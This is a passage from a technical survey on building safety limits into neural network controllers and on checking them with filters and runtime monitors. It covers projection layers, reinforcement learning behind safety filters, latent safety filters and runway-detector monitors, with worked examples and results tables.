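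Part of this 8% may come from a cautious limit. The barrier functions were stricter than avoiding a collision required, and in the plotted runs, the network with penalties appeared to miss the obstacles while breaking the limits. A less conservative barrier function might therefore reduce the cost without causing collisions. An outside filter also kept within the limits, but its cost was 948. However, the controller it corrected had been designed without obstacles in mind.

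### Why projection can slow training

Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. With a projection layer, some of these changes have no effect on the error. Suppose permitted outputs are zero or above, the ideal is 3, and the network's raw output is −2. The layer returns 0, and it would also return 0 for −1.9. The error is 3 in both cases, so training on this example does not raise the raw output.

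With several outputs, the signal disappears only in the direction that the projection removes. In the earlier example, (3, 5) and (2, 6) both become (4, 4), so they produce the same error. But (4, 6) becomes (5, 5), so moving from (3, 5) to (4, 6), parallel to the boundary, still affects the error. Training on other examples may shift the shared weights enough to bring the proposal back into the permitted set. Developers can also penalize the distance between y and P(y).

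ConstraintNet avoids slopes of exactly zero, but its signal fades near the corners. For an interval from l to u, where p is the weight on u, the output changes with the corresponding z at the rate

(u − l) × p(1 − p).

This rate is 0.25(u − l) in the middle of the interval and about 0.01(u − l) when p is 0.99. The network therefore learns slowly when the best action is at the edge of the permitted set, for example when a car should brake as hard as the limit allows. Its output can approach the edge but never reach it.

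### A controller that follows the car ahead

Brosowsky compared these designs in simulated adaptive cruise control. The network's inputs were the speeds and accelerations of its own car and the car ahead, and the distance between them. It output an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The main goal was to stay two seconds behind the car ahead.

The permitted set came from the responsibility-sensitive safety model, a published set of formulas for safe distances. It assumes that the car ahead may brake fully at any moment and that the following car may accelerate for a short reaction time before it brakes. The minimum distance is

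d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v and v_f are the speeds of the following car and the car ahead, τ is the reaction time, a is the acceleration during that time, and b and b_f are the braking rates of the two cars. Brosowsky set τ to 0.5 s, a to 3 m/s², b to 7 m/s² and b_f to 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the minimum distance is 18.4 m. The desired distance at that speed is 40 m, so the limit leaves the network plenty of room in normal traffic.

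Once the distance falls to the minimum, the only permitted action is full braking. To avoid a sudden change there, Brosowsky extended the model so that the highest permitted acceleration falls gradually as the car approaches the minimum distance. The lower limit comes from an industry standard for cruise control, and the system overrides it in an emergency.

The researcher trained six networks of each type on about 28 hours of simulated driving, then tested each network on 100 trips of up to five minutes. The table gives averages over the six.

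| Controller | Trips ending in a crash | Error in the two-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7% | 1.29 s |
| Command clipped after the network | 0% | 0.52 s |
| Projection layer | 0% | 0.82 s |
| ConstraintNet | 0% | 0.52 s |

The limit made the networks safer and more accurate. Passengers would have felt similar acceleration and jerk in all four cases. Without a limit, the only way to make crashes rare was to stop rewarding comfort, and even then a few occurred.

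These results only partly support building the limit into the network. ConstraintNet learned fastest and most steadily, but a simple clip outside the network gave the same final accuracy. Both methods had the limit in place during training and received its current value as an input, which may matter more than whether the limit is applied inside or outside the network. The projection layer's larger error is consistent with vanishing slopes, but the six networks trained with it varied so much that the difference could be chance.

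ConstraintNet drove badly with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256, and the error in the gap rose to 2.16 seconds, but it still had no crashes. The proof holds regardless of how well the network has learned, but it depends on the simulator, which gave the controller exact measurements and let other cars cut in only beyond the minimum distance. On a real road, a driver may cut in closer than that.

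### Limits on a network's steepness

Other designs restrict the calculation inside the network, usually so that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, so L is a limit on its steepness. Suppose each class score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and "pedestrian" leads "empty road" by 0.6. A change of size r in the image can lower the first score by at most r and raise the second by at most r. No change smaller than 0.3 can therefore reverse their order.

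Such a network is strictly less expressive because it can't represent any function steeper than L. This matters when a small difference in the image means a large difference in danger. A distant child might cover 10 by 20 pixels of a 640 by 480 colour image, with each of the 600 colour values differing from the road's by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The images with and without the child are then √(600 × 0.1²), or about 2.4, apart. Brightening the whole image by 0.01 changes all 921,600 values and moves it by √921,600 × 0.01, or 9.6. A network that must keep its answer under every change of size 9.6 will therefore give the same answer whether or not the child is there. If the network is to distinguish the two images and give both the same margin, the margin can't exceed half the distance between them, about 1.2, which covers a brightness change of only 0.13% of the scale.

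The way designers enforce the limit can cost more than the limit itself. The function |x| has slopes of −1 and 1, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 permits it. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + vₙ max(0, wₙx + bₙ),

and suppose its designers guarantee the limit by keeping the sum of the squared w's and the sum of the squared v's at 1 or less. The slope at any point is the sum of the products vᵢwᵢ for the neurons that are on. Let p be the sum of all the positive products, and q the sum of the negative ones without their signs. The slope always lies between −q and p, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives p + q ≤ 1. A V-shaped function with equal sides can therefore have slopes of at most ½ in either direction. Adding neurons to the layer doesn't help, because the argument holds for any n.

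A pair of neurons that sorts its inputs avoids this loss. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, the pair outputs the larger value followed by the smaller one. Multiplying these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adding the results gives exactly |x|, and both lists of weights still obey the limit.

### Training a network so that its safety can be proved

A limit on how a network responds to a whole range of inputs usually has to be proved after training, which can be hard even when the network is safe. For example, |x| can again be written as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. The true output is never above 1. A simple verifier tracks the range of each neuron separately, and each neuron can reach 1, so it can guarantee only that the output is at most 2, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never on together.

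Splitting the range at zero solves the problem because one neuron is off in each half. But each neuron that can switch on or off may double the number of cases. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a winning program that combines tighter bounds with such splitting. They still call neural network verification "an open problem". Developers can retrain a network that fails the check, but Leino and colleagues point out that the cycle of training and checking isn't guaranteed to end.

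Developers can instead train networks to be certifiable, by minimising the worst error that the computed bounds allow. This favours networks that are easy to analyse, and can steer training away from equally safe and accurate ones, such as the network for |x| above, because the bounds overstate their worst possible error.

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues found that a counterexample very close to a boundary may be valid or invalid depending on how the software does the calculation. Projection layers often place outputs exactly on a boundary, so engineers should make the limit slightly stricter than safety requires.

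### Fixed activation codes

A third kind of inner limit sets which groups of features should be active for each class. In *Monitor your models with Total Activation Classifiers*, Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues choose a binary code for every class before training and make the codes as different as possible. Small added layers summarise the activity of each layer of the classifier, and training makes these summaries match the code for the right class.

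Suppose the code for a stop sign is 1100 and the code for a speed limit is 1010. An image that produces (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) is close to the first code and far from the second, so the system reads it as a stop sign with high confidence. An image that produces (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) is equally far from both, and the system can reject it. These codes are hard-coded reference patterns, whereas a representation monitor uses recorded ones. But an engineer still can't trace an alarm to a hazard, and the system needs an alarm threshold, as before.

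Monteiro and colleagues report about the same accuracy as the original classifier and say that the codes help to detect deliberately altered images. The protection depends on secrecy, because an attacker who can see the monitor can defeat it. The codes also ignore how similar classes are, so the codes for two breeds of dog must differ as much as those for a dog and an aeroplane. The researchers expect that codes reflecting such similarities would work better. Developers can train the added layers without changing the classifier, which then loses no expressiveness.

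### Where the permitted set comes from

Each of these output layers enforces a limit that has to be supplied separately. Brosowsky and colleagues assume that the permitted set comes from a human expert, a rule-based model or a second neural network. Min and Azizan's layer needs A(x), l(x) and u(x) for every input. Leino and colleagues require a condition that a program can decide. This requirement is easy to meet for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles, speeds and times.

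Building the limit into the network leaves the problem of specifying the right limit. An output layer can keep a pedestrian detector's boxes inside the image, but it can't make the detector find every pedestrian. If a second network supplies the permitted set and also misses a child, the set will be wrong, and the layer will still keep the output inside it.

The lack of an alarm then becomes a disadvantage. With a projection layer, engineers can record the distance between the network's raw output y and its projection P(y), and investigate when that distance grows. They can't do this with ConstraintNet, because the network never produces a forbidden output.

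## Does a safety filter cost performance?

Projecting a single output onto a correct convex limit never moves it further from the ideal. But a controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, and correcting one changes the situations it faces later. Many researchers therefore expect a safety filter to reduce performance over a whole task. One reason is that hard limits restrict what a network can try during training, which may slow its learning and lower its final performance. Another is that a network trained without the filter may keep outputting forbidden actions, so the filter repeatedly overrides it and the machine jerks back and forth.

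*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither loss is inherent, and proves that a network trained behind an ideal filter can eventually do as well as the best controller that never causes a failure.

### Two decision problems

The proof concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that chooses an action a in each state s. Its return is the expected value of

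r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The safety-critical problem, as Oh and colleagues call it, is to find the policy with the highest return among those with zero probability of ever entering a failure state. The usual formulation of safe reinforcement learning limits violations only on average, so it can allow a rare crash.

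Let Ω be the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe in state s if every state that could follow it lies in Ω. A simplex monitor's recoverable set is often smaller than Ω because it depends on one particular fallback policy, which may not be the best possible one.

In the filtered problem, the network may propose any action. A filter φ converts the proposal a into a safe action φ(s, a), and the reward and the next state follow from that action. The network needs no information about the filter, which simply becomes part of how the environment responds. The theorem has three parts:

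1. If training starts in Ω, the machine never leaves Ω, whatever the network proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one, provided its other requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered problem is within ε of the best possible, then the policy and the filter together are within ε of the best safe policy in the safety-critical problem.

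The third part is the surprising one, and its proof compares two equations. In the safety-critical problem, the best attainable return V(s) satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what might happen. In the filtered problem, the maximum covers every proposal, but the filter converts each one first:

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

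Suppose a van is near a crossing and its neural network can output 10, 20, 30 or 40 km/h, but only 10 and 20 are safe. The filter leaves those two unchanged and lowers 30 and 40 to 20. The four outputs therefore produce only the two safe speeds, so the maximum over filtered outputs equals the maximum over safe speeds. Since this is true in every state, the two equations are identical. An equation of this type has only one solution, so the optimal values are the same in both cases.

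According to the theorem, using a filter to enforce the safety limit doesn't reduce performance below that of the best safe policy. A van that ignores crossings might still deliver more parcels than any safe van.

### What "sufficiently permissive" requires

Oh and colleagues summarise their result by saying that a "sufficiently permissive" filter does not reduce final performance. The theorem itself assumes a perfect filter, which meets two conditions in every state s in Ω:

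- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a for every safe proposal a.

The filter must therefore intervene exactly when a proposal could take the machine out of Ω. A stopping-distance rule that requires 60 m where 43 m is enough violates the second condition. A network trained with this rule would learn the best way to drive with a 60 m gap, which may be slower than the best safe way to drive.

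The proof would still work for a stricter filter, as long as it left at least one best safe action available in every state. But engineers rarely know the best action beforehand, and it differs from task to task. A perfect filter works for every task, so engineers would need to compute it only once for a given machine and set of failures.

The theorem also assumes that the environment and the filter don't change, and that the filter stays in place after training. A network isn't penalized for proposing an unsafe action that the filter corrects, so its proposals may be dangerous without the filter. For example, Phan and colleagues' pendulum controllers kept proposing unrecoverable actions after training behind a monitor.

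### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Exact methods can compute a perfect filter only for machines with up to about six continuous state variables. Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned rewards for driving fast along the edge of a circle inside the wall. The car's observations contained 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, so they used reinforcement learning to train a fallback and an estimate of whether the car could still avoid failure.

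They built two filters from these parts. The value-based filter compared the estimate with a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car safely slowed almost to a stop. They compared both filters with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and with constrained policy optimization, which limits expected violations. Under soft actor-critic, a violation ended the attempt. They trained each method five times and compared violations after 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

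The car had no violations in any run of either task with the rollout-based filter. It had some with the value-based filter, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. In Goal, both filtered networks ended with about the same return as soft actor-critic. In Circle, the network behind the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than the others. Constrained policy optimization lagged in both tasks. With further training, it caught up in Goal but stayed below the network with the rollout-based filter in Circle.

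Circle suits a filter well because trying to go faster takes the car towards the wall, and the filter prevents many attempts from ending there. In Goal, many starting points had a direct path with no obstacle, and the filter made less difference to learning.

These tests show that a filter need not lower the return, but they don't test the theorem under its own conditions because neither filter was perfect. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations. Training the fallback took 2 million simulated steps, at least 13 times the number allotted to either task, and the violation count excludes those steps.

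### How long learning takes

The theorem describes the end result of learning, and Oh and colleagues leave how fast learning gets there to future work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Designers can treat such a filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or make it the last layer of the network. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same in both cases, but add that this offers "limited practical guidance" for continuous actions, because training rarely finds the best policy.

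Both arrangements can weaken the training signal, as a projection layer does, because the filter turns many proposals into one action. If the highest safe acceleration is 1 m/s² and the best is 0.5, proposals of 1.5, 2 and 3 m/s² all become 1 and get the same reward. When the filter is in the environment, a second network called the critic estimates the return of each proposal, and a perfect critic would give every proposal above 1 the same value. An inaccurate critic may still give lower proposals higher values, so the problem is often milder than when the filter is in the last layer.

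Markgraf and colleagues compared putting the filter in the network's last layer with putting it in the environment, using a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task. With an algorithm that outputs one definite action per state, several runs failed to converge when the filter was in the last layer, but none failed when it was in the environment. For a class of algorithms that choose actions at random from a learned distribution, the two arrangements produced identical networks.

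A common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

w‖a − φ(s, a)‖².

The penalty grows with the size of the correction, so training again favors lowering the network's proposal from 2 to 1.9. Markgraf and colleagues developed a counterpart for filters in the last layer. In every task, either this counterpart or an older remedy did at least as well as a penalized filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

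The penalty also changes the network's training objective. On the pendulum, large values of w could lower performance considerably. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, the remedies slightly reduced the return of one of the two algorithms. A designer who uses a penalty to speed up learning can therefore end up with a controller that stays further from the limit than safety requires.

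### Filters added after training, and learned filters

Engineers often attach a filter to a network that someone has already trained. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) puts an upper bound on the return this can cost. By the theorem in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026), the loss is at most

√2 γ ε √δ / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the most that a single departure from the policy can change the return, and δ measures how far the filter alters the policy's choice of actions. If the filter changes nothing, the loss is zero. But with γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound permits a loss of 1,400. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the whole return can't exceed 100, so the bound is too loose to predict the cost in such a case.

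Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, measured the loss directly. Their filter is a network that learns from experience which actions are dangerous, without equations of motion. In another version of the Circle task, a policy trained behind this filter had a return of 19.2 and no violations. When training ignored the filter, the average return fell to 9.0, with large differences between three training runs, and 1.6% of test runs were unsafe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

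Part of this loss occurs because an ordinary filter chooses the smallest correction at each step, even if that leads to larger corrections later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections to this choice. Its performance guarantee depends on how good the estimate is, and the permitted error may grow with the length of the task.

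Zhang and colleagues also tried their filter on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its whole body out of an area representing a person. While walking, the robot stayed out in 80.37% of 4,096 runs without the filter and in 99.95% with it, and its return with the filter was 97% of its return without it. In a harder test, the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run. The filter then raised the share of safe runs from 21.5% to 85.5%, but the return fell from 123 to 80 because the robot fell away from the person instead of keeping its balance.

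This loss doesn't contradict the theorem, since even the best safe policy may sometimes have to fall. Some pushes may also have left no safe action, and the theorem doesn't cover such states. Zhang and colleagues say the theorem gives no guarantee for their controller, because a learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

### What the filter has to measure

A perfect filter would compute φ(s, a) from the true state s, but a real one has only sensor readings, which may not include whatever makes an action dangerous.

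In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot arm an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The robot had to avoid spilling rice, so tilting the bottle was safe only if it was empty. A world model predicted whether a planned movement would cause a spill, and a filter stopped the movement if the predicted probability was too high. In one version, the world model used only camera images, which showed a spill once it had happened but not whether the bottle was full. In the other, it also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

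The researchers set both filters to accept about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. The filters were equally safe in 50 trials with a full bottle, where each allowed 14% of the pours. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, the filter with touch needlessly refused 40% of the pours, and the camera-only filter needlessly refused 82%.

The fallback can also fail when the robot lacks information. In a second test, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. It failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with only an ordinary camera, but succeeded in all 20 when it also had an infrared camera, which measures temperature. Kim and colleagues then trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones and ran the robot without the infrared camera. It again lifted the pan every time, but earlier and at more variable temperatures. The training had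 given it a working fallback, but it still couldn't measure how close the wax was to overheating.

### When safe and unsafe cases share a code

An encoder may also discard necessary information that the sensors recorded, so that a safe scene and a dangerous one end up with the same latent state, or code. Suppose 90 safe cases and 10 unsafe ones share a code, and the network proposes the same action in all of them. A filter that reads only the code and the action can't distinguish these cases, so to catch all 10 unsafe ones it has to reject the 90 safe ones too.

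A better classifier can't help, because given that code, the probability of danger is 10% for every case. Accepting cases at random doesn't help either. A filter that accepted each case with a probability of 30% would, on average, let through 3 dangerous cases and still reject 63 safe ones. Only a different code or another source of information can separate the dangerous cases from the safe ones.

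Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work out how much margin such a filter needs. Let h(x) be a measure of safety that is negative when the physical state x is unsafe. For each code z, they choose a reference state x_z and define

D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x with code z.

Suppose h is the gap in front of a van minus its stopping distance, which is 33 m when the van is empty and 40 m when it is loaded. If the code ignores load and treats every van as empty, it overestimates h for a loaded van by 7 m, so D is 7 m. The filter can remain safe by adding a 7 m margin, but empty vans then have to leave a gap 7 m longer than they need.

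If D has no upper limit, no margin is enough. In one constructed system, a hidden quantity grows until the system is unsafe, while the code stays constant. The world model predicts the code perfectly, so a monitor that checks its predictions can't detect the danger, and neither can any other monitor that reads only the codes and commands.

### Measuring the overlap

It is hard to find shared codes in real data, because a network gives almost every image a slightly different one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, therefore group similar codes and similar actions into cells. They need only recorded actions with labels that show which were hazards. If cell j contains aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards, then

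overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

Suppose one cell holds 90 safe actions and 10 hazards, and another holds 900 safe actions and no hazards. The overlap, meaning the share of safe actions that are in a cell with a hazard, is 90/990, or about 9%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard has to refuse every cell that contains one, so it refuses at least this share of the safe actions, and exactly this share if it refuses no other cells.

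The overlap depends on the size of the cells, and a single hazard makes every safe action in its cell count toward the overlap. A trained classifier can separate cases within a cell, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap includes. The measure is therefore better for comparing representations than for predicting how a particular filter will behave.

Mootz and colleagues trained a classifier to give each proposed action a danger score, and the filters they ran refused any action that scored at or above a threshold. They set the threshold using 598 hazards held out of training. For a permitted miss rate of 2%, the threshold is the 11th lowest of these hazards' scores, since 0.02 × 599 is just under 12. A new hazard from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

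This conformal bound holds for any classifier, but a poor one gives some hazards low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the filter refuse more safe actions. The bound applies to each hazard separately, so at a miss rate of 2%, a filter that encounters 50 hazards could be expected to accept one.

### Three designs in a maze

Mootz and colleagues tested three designs on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. A block sits in a random place and appears in the camera images, but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. Each action consists of five pushes, and when the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the five pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 runs of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of these actions were hazards.

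The designs differ in where the safety labels enter the training:

- **Unchanged representation.** A classifier reads the 192 numbers of a world model that had no safety labels in its training.
- **Joint training.** The world model also learns to predict the safety labels, and a classifier reads the resulting 192 numbers.
- **Separate safety encoder.** A second network learns from the labels alone and compresses the observations into 20 numbers for the classifier. The world model stays unchanged.

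The researchers also made 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

| Result at a permitted miss rate of 2% | Unchanged representation | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
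|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in contact with a wall or the block | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its runs ended in a contact. The safety encoder removed most of the contacts without reducing the share of goals reached. Runs with the other two filters had even fewer contacts, but those filters stopped the planner before it reached most of its goals.

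All three filters accepted about 2% of the hazards, as the bound requires. But the filter on the unchanged representation accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, because its encoder had discarded the block almost completely. A filter can therefore satisfy a bound on its average miss rate and still have a much higher miss rate for one kind of hazard.

The difference in refusals also depends on how strict the filter has to be. At a permitted miss rate of 0.2%, the filter on the unchanged representation refused 67% of safe actions, and the filter on the safety encoder refused 28%. At a permitted miss rate of 20%, all three designs refused about 4%.

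Lost information may not explain the whole difference. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the full state, including the block's exact position, which is more than it refused with the safety encoder. The full state contains everything the classifier needs, so the form of the information must matter too. The results come from one maze and one type of world model, with a single training run for each of the two designs that use a world model's numbers. The researchers calibrated the filters on random actions, so the conformal bound doesn't strictly cover the actions the planner chose.

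The unchanged representation and the safety encoder both let the world model represent whatever helps the task. With the unchanged representation, the filter makes needless refusals because its classifier can't recover what the encoder dropped. The safety encoder adds another network that has to process every image, and it can't recover anything the sensors never recorded. It is also a second recogniser, which critics of fixed limits said a check on perception would need.

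Joint training is the only design that pushes the representation itself to change, and here it brought almost no benefit. It is unknown how much this change would hurt the planner's performance, because the planner used the original world model in every test.

### When the cost is zero

In principle, a filter does not reduce performance relative to the best safe policy if it has the true state, leaves a best safe action available in every state, and stays in place from training to deployment, and if training continues until it converges. The experiments suggest that violating some of these conditions matters much more than violating others. Zhang and colleagues' learned filter was only approximate, yet the walking robot lost just 3% of its return. Leaving the filter out of training lowered the return in their Circle task by about half, and filtering on a representation that had lost the block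 cut the number of goals reached in the maze by nearly half. Engineers can avoid the first of these large losses by training the network behind its filter. Avoiding the second requires a better source of information, because a more accurate classifier on the same representation would not supply what is missing.

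## How many errors monitors catch, and how many correct outputs they reject

Perfect filters exist only in theorems and for very simple machines, so engineers need to know how often real monitors are right. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on the same runway detector, so fixed rules and learned checks can be compared directly.

### The runway experiment

The detector is a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used network that draws boxes around objects. It had to find the runway in synthetic images of landings. The researchers started with 12,212 training images from a public dataset for this task and kept the 64% that fell within the written operating domain. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 further runways.

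An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. The overlap between the drawn box and the true box had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together. A box of the right size therefore failed if it was shifted sideways by more than about 18% of its width, so some of the errors may be slightly misplaced boxes.

The position monitor is the hard-coded check that six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operating domain. The image monitor calculates each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The representation monitor is a box monitor on the detector's last layer.

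The table gives the results per 1,000 test images. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's table. The last column shows how many errors a monitor would catch on average if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
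| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Position | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% | 41 |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% | 39 |
| Representation | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% | 21 |
| Position and representation | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% | 56 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% | 82 |

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that the network found 78.1% of the runways. Every image contains exactly one runway, so the network should have erred on at least 219 images per 1,000. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison between monitors.

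Together, the three monitors catch 97 errors, almost half of the total, but they also reject 39% of the correct outputs. The network is wrong on 105 of the 592 images they accept, or more than one in six. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 82 errors, so most of the fall in missed errors comes from rejecting so many images.

The position monitor does little better than chance. The network errs on 22.4% of the images outside the operating domain and 19.6% of those inside it, even though its training images all came from inside. Position is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular output is right. The monitor can still help keep an aircraft within conditions its designers have analysed.

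The representation monitor is better at picking out errors, which make up about 38% of its rejections, nearly twice the overall error rate. Adding the image monitor to the other two catches 23 more errors but rejects 108 more correct outputs. Errors make up 17.6% of these extra rejections, which is no higher than their share of the images that the other two monitors accepted. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that acting on every alarm from several detectors may similarly increase false alarms in robots.

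Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical systems. But they judged each image separately, and a landing aircraft records many in a row. A later image could correct a brief error, but not if one view of a runway confuses the network for several seconds.

### Corrupted images

The researchers then altered the test images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The position monitor can't detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stays the same, so the researchers tested only the other two monitors. The table shows three of the fifteen cases, with figures again per 1,000 images.

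| Corruption | Network errors | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct outputs rejected | Representation monitor: errors caught | Representation monitor: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |
| Strongest fog | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |

Under the strongest noise, the image monitor misses no errors because it rejects every image. The representation monitor misses 769 errors, and the error rate among the images it accepts is 88.6%, higher than the 81.6% without a monitor.

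Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor that reads the network's values is sensitive to anything that disturbs the network. How they built this monitor may also matter, because its boxes come from values that accompanied detected runways. When noise prevents the network from detecting anything, the monitor may have nothing to compare.

In the strongest fog, the network still classifies 707 images correctly, but the image monitor rejects 666 of them. The researchers consider such losses acceptable because these corruptions are relatively rare in practice. They recommend running the image monitor first and using the representation monitor on the remaining images. But on medium frosted blur, both monitors catch slightly fewer errors than random rejection would.

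### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The fog results show the difference between an unusual input and a wrong output. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, defined it precisely. If f(x) is the network's output for an input x and Ω(x) is the correct output, the network's scope is

D = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

An ideal monitor rejects every input outside D. An out-of-distribution detector instead rejects unusual inputs, including some that the network handles correctly. It also accepts familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

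The boundary between normal and "unusual" inputs is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten kinds of object. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. A monitor that classifies images at a factor of 2 as unusual rejects about four correct outputs for every error, while one that classifies them as normal accepts an error in about one image in five.

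The researchers then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using labels that marked the unusual test images, to measure how many errors it would catch. When the unusual images showed classes the network didn't know, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were altered versions of familiar ones or were designed to fool the network.

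Even this figure overstates the detector's performance, because the test sets contained so many images from unknown classes. Suppose a network errs on 63 of 1,000 familiar images and on all of 1,000 images from unknown classes. A detector that flags every unknown-class image and no familiar ones catches 1,000 of the 1,063 errors, or 94%. With only ten unknown-class images, it catches 10 of 73 errors, or 14%. On a road where unknown objects are rare, most of a network's errors could therefore be on familiar ones.

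The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 settings, Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it had no such lead at detecting unusual images. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch.

A monitor's false alarm rate can also overstate its errors. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses a large second recogniser to confirm each object that a detector reports, and treats unconfirmed objects as unusual. It was counted as wrongly flagging 5% of the detections it should have accepted. But 4.73 of those 5 percentage points came from mistakes by the detector that a safety engineer would want flagged, such as a wrong class or a box with no object in it.

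*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual benchmark for monitors of object detectors scores a monitor only on the objects the detector reports. The benchmark therefore doesn't count unknown objects that the detector overlooks, although overlooking an object can be as hazardous as mislabeling it. In one of the benchmark's sets of unusual images, the detector reported nothing in up to 59% of the images.

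### Rules extracted from a taxiing network

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a monitored network repeatedly steers a machine. The network is TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system for guiding aircraft along taxiways. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from a camera image.

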